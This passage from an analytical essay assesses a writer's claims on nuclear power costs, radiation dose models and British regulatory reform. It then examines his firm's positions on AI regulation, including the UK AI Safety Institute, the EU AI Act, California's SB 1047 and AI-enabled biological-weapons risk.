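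The strongest opposing evidence comes from INWORKS, a study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, updated in 2023. It found that deaths from solid cancers rose in line with radiation dose, and that the risk might be higher than earlier research suggested.

One of Chalmers's two main objections is that the researchers subtracted background radiation, which for most workers exceeded their dose at work. This would create a false trend only if workers with higher doses at work also tended to live in places with more, or less, background radiation. His better objection is that the lowest-dose group probably included more office staff, who tend to be richer and healthier. He reports that cancer risk jumped by 6% in the next group and then stayed flat up to 300 milligrays (about 300 millisieverts). If radiation had caused the jump, the risk should have kept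 rising with dose.

It remains unclear whether very low doses of radiation do a little harm or none. A letter in *The linear no-threshold theory*, published in Physics Today, argues that the disagreement matters less for one person than for a large population, and that regulators need estimates for whole populations to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

### What makes a reactor expensive?

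Chalmers's cost figures are about American regulation in general. Between 1973 and 1980, the amount of cabling in a US nuclear project nearly doubled and the amount of concrete rose by 80%. He blames the decade's new rules for a 176% increase in plant costs by 1980. But some of those rules had little to do with small routine doses of radiation. For example, there would still be a reason to require emergency cooling if regulators abandoned the linear model, because it protects against accidents that could expose people to doses far above any plausible threshold.

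France is also evidence that the dose model isn't the whole problem. The European Atomic Energy Community adopted ALARA in 1980, and France still opened dozens of reactors afterwards. The difference was how hard the authorities pushed.

In *The promise, peril and pragmatism of Britain's nuclear "renaissance"*, Khanna and Jarvis (2025) consider economics and financing the biggest barrier to new nuclear power in Britain. The cost of Hinkley Point C, the plant that EDF is building in Somerset, has risen from £18 billion to over £35 billion, and completion has slipped from 2025 to as late as 2031. They don't estimate how much of the increase is due to regulation, and separating its share would be difficult because regulatory delay also increases financing costs.

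Suppose a plant costs £10 billion before interest, and the builder spends the money evenly during construction. At 7% interest, the total is about £12.3 billion if construction takes six years, but £16.7 billion if it takes fourteen. Borrowing at 3% would cut the slower plant's total to £12.4 billion, saving almost as much as building it eight years faster. Britain is trying to lower financing costs by letting developers charge electricity customers during construction, but this moves some of the risk from investors to households.

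The Welsh project also ended because of financing. The ONR approved the GE Hitachi design in 2017, but Hitachi suspended the project in 2019 after failing to agree a funding deal with the government.

Some regulatory costs have nothing to do with radiation. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that three measures to protect fish at Hinkley will cost more than $926 million. One is a network of underwater speakers that should save less than one salmon a year, along with some rarer fish. The network looks like a terrible use of money, but the three measures together are only about 2% of the plant's cost.

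Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and thinks regulation is central to its decline. He also blames the industry's near-monopolies, which he says have little reason to cut costs or challenge bad decisions.

### Would wind and solar be cheaper?

Khanna and Jarvis suggest that offshore wind, cables to Europe and customers who shift their demand could provide a reliable supply more cheaply than a large nuclear expansion. A letter in The Guardian's *Response to Tim Gregory* (2025) cites a Royal Society study's stronger conclusion that wind and solar with long-duration storage would cost less than any system that included nuclear power. In 2022 Claverton Energy quoted an estimate that 7 gigawatts of wind would generate 40% more electricity than Hinkley at 30–50% of the cost per unit, and take half as long to build.

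A dark, still week in January is the harder problem. WISE International (2025), which campaigns against nuclear power, argues that gas plants could cover these periods and stand idle for most of the year. The government's clean power plan already limits gas to about 5% of supply. But Policy@Manchester (2024) estimates that reactors could save up to £14 billion a year by running at full power all the time and supporting the grid when wind and solar fall short. It compares reactors with gas, so it doesn't refute the Royal Society study.

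Chalmers's claim that nuclear power is the "only way out" therefore looks too strong. A claim that some nuclear power would make a low-carbon grid cheaper would be easier to defend, but that still depends on building reactors for much less than Hinkley.

### What has Britain changed?

Fingleton's review made 47 recommendations in November 2025. The government accepted all of them in principle, and in March 2026 it published a plan to carry them out by the end of 2027.

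That plan, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), keeps the linear model and the legal dose limits. But ministers call the ONR's much lower target of 0.02 millisieverts for public exposure overly conservative, since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. They asked an expert panel to define acceptable risk and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. These changes are much closer to what Chalmers's readers wanted than to abandoning the linear model, and they deal more directly with cases like the Welsh filters.

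The ONR now coordinates the other regulators on major projects. Ministers plan to merge it with the defence nuclear regulator, make it consider growth, climate and national security, and set up a commission to settle disputes between regulators.

The regulatory overhaul has been slow. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by September. The risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The ONR has published new guidance on how inspectors should use examples of good practice. Its revised safety principles are expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

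The government also wants to cut design assessments to two years, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026). Even if a design submitted today met that target, and construction then took six years as in France, the reactor wouldn't produce power until the end of 2034, far too late for data centres opening in the next few years. Rolls-Royce SMR plans to build three small reactors at Wylfa in Wales. Factory production might make them quicker to build, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

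In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the reforms include no comparison of nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The criticism is fair if the review is used as evidence for Chalmers's wider claim, because Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

People also disagree about how close a regulator should get to its industry. In November the head of the ONR signed a joint letter with nuclear chief executives that called for faster reform. *Former nuclear chief inspector 'uncomfortable' with letter sent to chancellor* (Pashby, 2026) reports a former chief inspector's view that a regulator can't share a purpose with the companies it regulates. Devanney would probably disagree, since he thinks France succeeded because it had no independent regulator. But Chalmers's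 history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports the inspector. The commission promoted nuclear power while regulating it, and the distrust this caused helped bring about the strict rules that Chalmers now wants to loosen.

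## Where does Chalmers stand on AI regulation and AI safety?

None of Chalmers's eight articles for Works in Progress is about AI law. Reletter shows the openings of five of the newsletter's 21 issues, and none mentions the EU AI Act or the danger of an AI catastrophe. Other issues may discuss them, but for now Chalmers's personal position on both is unclear.

In the Turing post, Chalmers welcomed Britain's AI Safety Institute because he thought academics had too much control over the government's AI work. Someone could think that regardless of how dangerous they considered AI.

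Chalmers dealt more directly with AI regulation and safety in the State of AI Report, Air Street's annual survey of research, industry, politics and safety. Air Street Capital (2023) thanked him as one of three colleagues who helped with that year's edition, which described deep divisions among AI experts and little progress towards global rules. *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024), which named him as an author, introduces him as Air Street's platform lead and a regular writer for Air Street Press who had come from Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy. Its launch summary (Air Street Capital, 2024) takes little position of its own and mainly describes the research, reporting that researchers had learned more about models' weaknesses and possible misuse and had proposed fixes.

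Chalmers probably also worked on some of the firm's unsigned essays about AI law and AI risk. These essays take much clearer positions, but the positions are those of a firm that invests in AI companies.

### Britain's light approach

In late summer 2023, before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, Air Street Press defended the government's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Ministers wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, already knew how to set standards for medical devices, and the privacy regulator had investigated facial recognition. Air Street Press pointed out that when personal computers arrived, Britain adapted consumer standards and passed the Computer Misuse Act to deal with specific problems once they appeared, but never passed a general law on computing.

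This works well for software that reads X-rays, but less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because no existing regulator is clearly responsible for that. To fill this gap, the firm looked to a new government taskforce with £100 million and a remit to work on safety. It also praised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, for getting OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their most powerful models without passing a law. But companies can withdraw from a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

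The firm said AI companies should develop the technology safely, and noted that its 2021 report had criticised the big labs for having small safety teams. It also accepted that Britain might need tighter rules as AI became more capable. AI capabilities have grown greatly since 2023, so a reader who agreed with the essay then could consistently support stricter rules now.

### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

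The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In its essay on government investment, Air Street Press promised to monitor the new institute "with interest" and hoped it would be free to move quickly, so that it didn't become "ATI mark II", a second Alan Turing Institute. The firm was dismayed that the government would have only an "interim" scientific report ready for the next summit, in South Korea. It called this "an unserious timescale" for such a fast-moving field.

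These are complaints about how slow and badly run the state can be. They don't show what the firm thought of the risks, since someone who expected a catastrophe would have even more reason to want the report sooner.

The complaint about the report was a bit harsh. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, published the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* on 17 May 2024, about six months after the first summit, which is quick for an international panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with advisers from many countries. The full version followed in January 2025.

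That same month, *Vibe shifts*, an unsigned Air Street Press essay, called the institute "genuinely world-leading". The firm had a personal connection to the institute, whose chair, Hogarth, was Benaich's former co-author. But it also had a good reason for the praise, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their most powerful models to the British institute or its American counterpart for testing before release.

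The institute had also hired people who could do the testing. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, as the government shifted its focus towards crime and national security. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask, released some of its research software, and announced joint work with Germany. The fear that it would become a second Turing Institute now looks misplaced.

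### What the EU AI Act requires

The firm's 2023 essay contrasted Britain's approach with the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. In May 2025, Air Street Press published an article about the Act by Cutler, an independent writer, with Benaich as editor. Cutler describes four tiers of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets extensive requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare. Limited-risk systems must meet disclosure rules, and almost everything else has no special duties.

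General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The 2026 AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left most of the others in place:

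| Part of the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | Since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | Since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys | August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

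Cutler thinks the Act will probably be obsolete before it fully applies. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4 came out. The firm had similarly complained in 2023 that the first draft ignored large general-purpose models and that legislators had added them in a "slapdash" way.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) calls this story incomplete because the original proposal regulated uses of AI rather than the technology. It placed strict duties on systems that screen job applicants, but not on spam filters. Uuk is right that this part has aged fairly well, since a system that unfairly rejects applicants is the same problem whichever model it runs on. The threshold of 10^25 calculations will probably age worse, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power.

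The firm's prediction about enforcement proved more accurate. In 2023 it saw little sign that member states were preparing to enforce the rules, and the Commission later justified the delay partly by saying that national authorities and technical standards weren't ready.

The firm also wrongly predicted that each country would need a single new AI regulator, which would take decisions about medical AI away from medical experts. The European Parliament's draft included that requirement, but the final law lets countries use several existing regulators. Pieter Garicano, who writes about European growth for the newsletter Silicon Continent, made the opposite complaint in 2024, that at least 50 different authorities would govern AI. Satisfying both critics is hard because using regulators who know each field means having many regulators.

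Cutler would prefer one powerful European authority, whereas the firm argued in 2023 for leaving AI to regulators in each field. Air Street Press has published both views, so the fact that it published an article is weak evidence that Chalmers agrees with it.

### Does regulation hold back European AI?

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* predicts that the Act and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, will together make Europe miss the AI transformation. Air Street's 2023 essay makes the milder claim that GDPR reduced competition and strengthened the largest companies. No signed text supports attributing either claim to Chalmers.

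The best evidence is about GDPR. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and reported a 26% fall in Europe relative to America. European investment could still have grown over that period. For example, if it had risen by 11% while American investment rose by 50%, the relative fall would also have been 26%.

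The method assumes that investment in the two places would have moved in parallel without GDPR. This is uncertain, especially because a large American corporate tax cut took effect in January 2018. On the other hand, many American companies had European customers, so they also had to comply with GDPR, which would make the comparison understate the damage. GDPR probably reduced investment, at least for a while, but the exact number is less certain.

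The AI Act might do less harm because its strictest rules cover fewer businesses. Almost every company holds personal data, whereas the Commission estimated in 2021 that only 5–15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. A company that uses AI to filter spam or write code has little to do under the Act, but start-ups in the high-risk areas have much more. Garicano gives the example of a company building an AI tutor, which would need impact assessments, certificates, audits and monitoring for as long as the product exists.

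Uncertainty can also put off companies that the strict rules don't cover. Matthias Fuchs, who runs an AI automation agency in Berlin, told Cutler that about 60% of the prototypes his agency had built for mid-sized German firms had never left the lab. He said potential clients were banning tools like ChatGPT because they weren't sure how to comply with the Act. His explanation is plausible, but companies abandon prototypes for many reasons, and Fuchs gives no figure for similar firms outside the EU. One of Cutler's readers asked why a company would wait for rules that were still years away, and blamed a lack of entrepreneurship.

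The same reader disputed Cutler's main example of European bureaucracy, that researchers wait up to six months for time on the EU's shared supercomputers. The reader, a PhD student with hardly any publications, had filled in the forms in a couple of hours and received 200,000 hours of computing within two weeks. Both accounts could be right, because Cutler's sources are mostly about the largest projects.

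Regulation also can't explain why Europe fell behind. Chirac was already worrying about the lack of a European Google 13 years before GDPR took effect. The shortage of venture capital and the cost of restructuring, which the LSE paper emphasises, are better explanations for a gap that old. Fragmented markets are another, and an EU-wide law could help with those if it replaced 27 national ones. But the last Commission also passed laws on digital competition, online safety and cybersecurity, as Meyers (2025) points out in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. A young company may have to comply with several of them at once.

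GDPR is a good reason to worry about the AI Act, but nobody has yet measured the Act's own effect on investment. Repealing the Act would probably help some start-ups but leave most of Europe's disadvantage in place.

### California and the case for good faith

The firm was more alarmed by SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take safety precautions and accept liability for some catastrophic harms. In an unsigned Air Street Press essay from June 2024, *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, the firm argued that the bill would raise costs and damage open-source research.

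One objection was to the bill's drafting, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one of those. If a company trained a huge model badly, much smaller models might match it and fall under the law. The problem was real but fixable, and legislators later dropped the comparison and limited the bill to models that cost over $100 million to train.

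The firm's other main objection was that developers would have had to show that their model couldn't make it easier to cause $500 million of damage. The firm thought a search engine or a good library would struggle to pass that test.

It also pointed out that safety campaigners often say their proposals would affect only a tiny fraction of models, when that fraction includes most of the capable models people want to use. This is a good point, and it applies to the AI Act too, because thousands of companies build products on the general-purpose models that only a few train.

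Much of the essay, though, criticises the firm's own side. The firm told opponents of the bill to stop questioning safety advocates' motives, take their best arguments seriously and propose alternatives. It particularly objected to the argument that big technology companies were using safety fears to get rules that would hurt their smaller rivals. Those companies hadn't lobbied for the Californian bill, and the firm said they would have stopped GDPR if they could. In 2023, the firm had written that the companies welcomed GDPR. The later claim is more convincing, since GDPR has cost them billions in fines.

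California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, urged supporters of safety regulation to learn from the defeat and tailor their next proposals. A year later, California passed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That outcome fits the firm's advice that opponents could remove the worst parts of such laws but would never stop all of them.

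### Biological weapons and existential risk

The firm's most careful writing on catastrophic risk is an unsigned essay on biological weapons from December 2024. Air Street Press doubted that chatbots made an attack much easier, and noted that OpenAI and the RAND Corporation had found no added risk compared with using the internet. It said that to change its mind, researchers would have to show that attackers could manage without a good laboratory or that AI reduced the need for one. They would also have to show that models could help attackers solve practical problems along the way, and that this would make attackers more likely to choose biological weapons.

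Its main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The cult had earlier tried to make biological weapons. It had money, land and a trained biologist, but failed because it lacked the right expertise and materials and its equipment kept breaking. The firm takes this as evidence that such attacks are hard. They are, but the cult failed partly because it lacked knowledge that a good AI adviser might supply.

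The firm was more worried about specialist biology models, which can help to design proteins, and about states such as North Korea that have the scientists and laboratories to use them. Laws based on computing power may miss these models, because small ones can be very capable. One company's 98-billion-parameter model was only slightly better on some tasks than an earlier one with 650 million. The firm wanted better safeguards, including screening of DNA orders and early-warning systems, but saw no reason to slow the research. It invests in AI drug design and invited biodefence start-ups to get in touch, so it stood to gain from these policies.

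The reassurance about chatbots became less convincing in 2025, when both Anthropic and OpenAI put extra safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This was a precaution and doesn't meet all three of the firm's conditions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that experts still disagree about the danger, partly because no AI-enabled attack has happened.

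*Vibe shifts* applied a similar scepticism to AI risk in general. The firm thought the debate had cooled because many alarming predictions hadn't come true. It said that many of the attacks researchers had found on models were too convoluted to work in practice, and that AI agents were too brittle for the most sophisticated crimes. But it also said that people tend to underestimate a technology's long-term effects. Its argument was a reasonable reply to people who expected disaster by 2024, but agents have become far more capable since January 2025, so it provides much less reassurance about the models of 2026.

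The firm also expected the incoming Trump administration to care little about safety. But that administration issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and obtained a promise of early testing much like the one Anthropic had given Sunak three years earlier.
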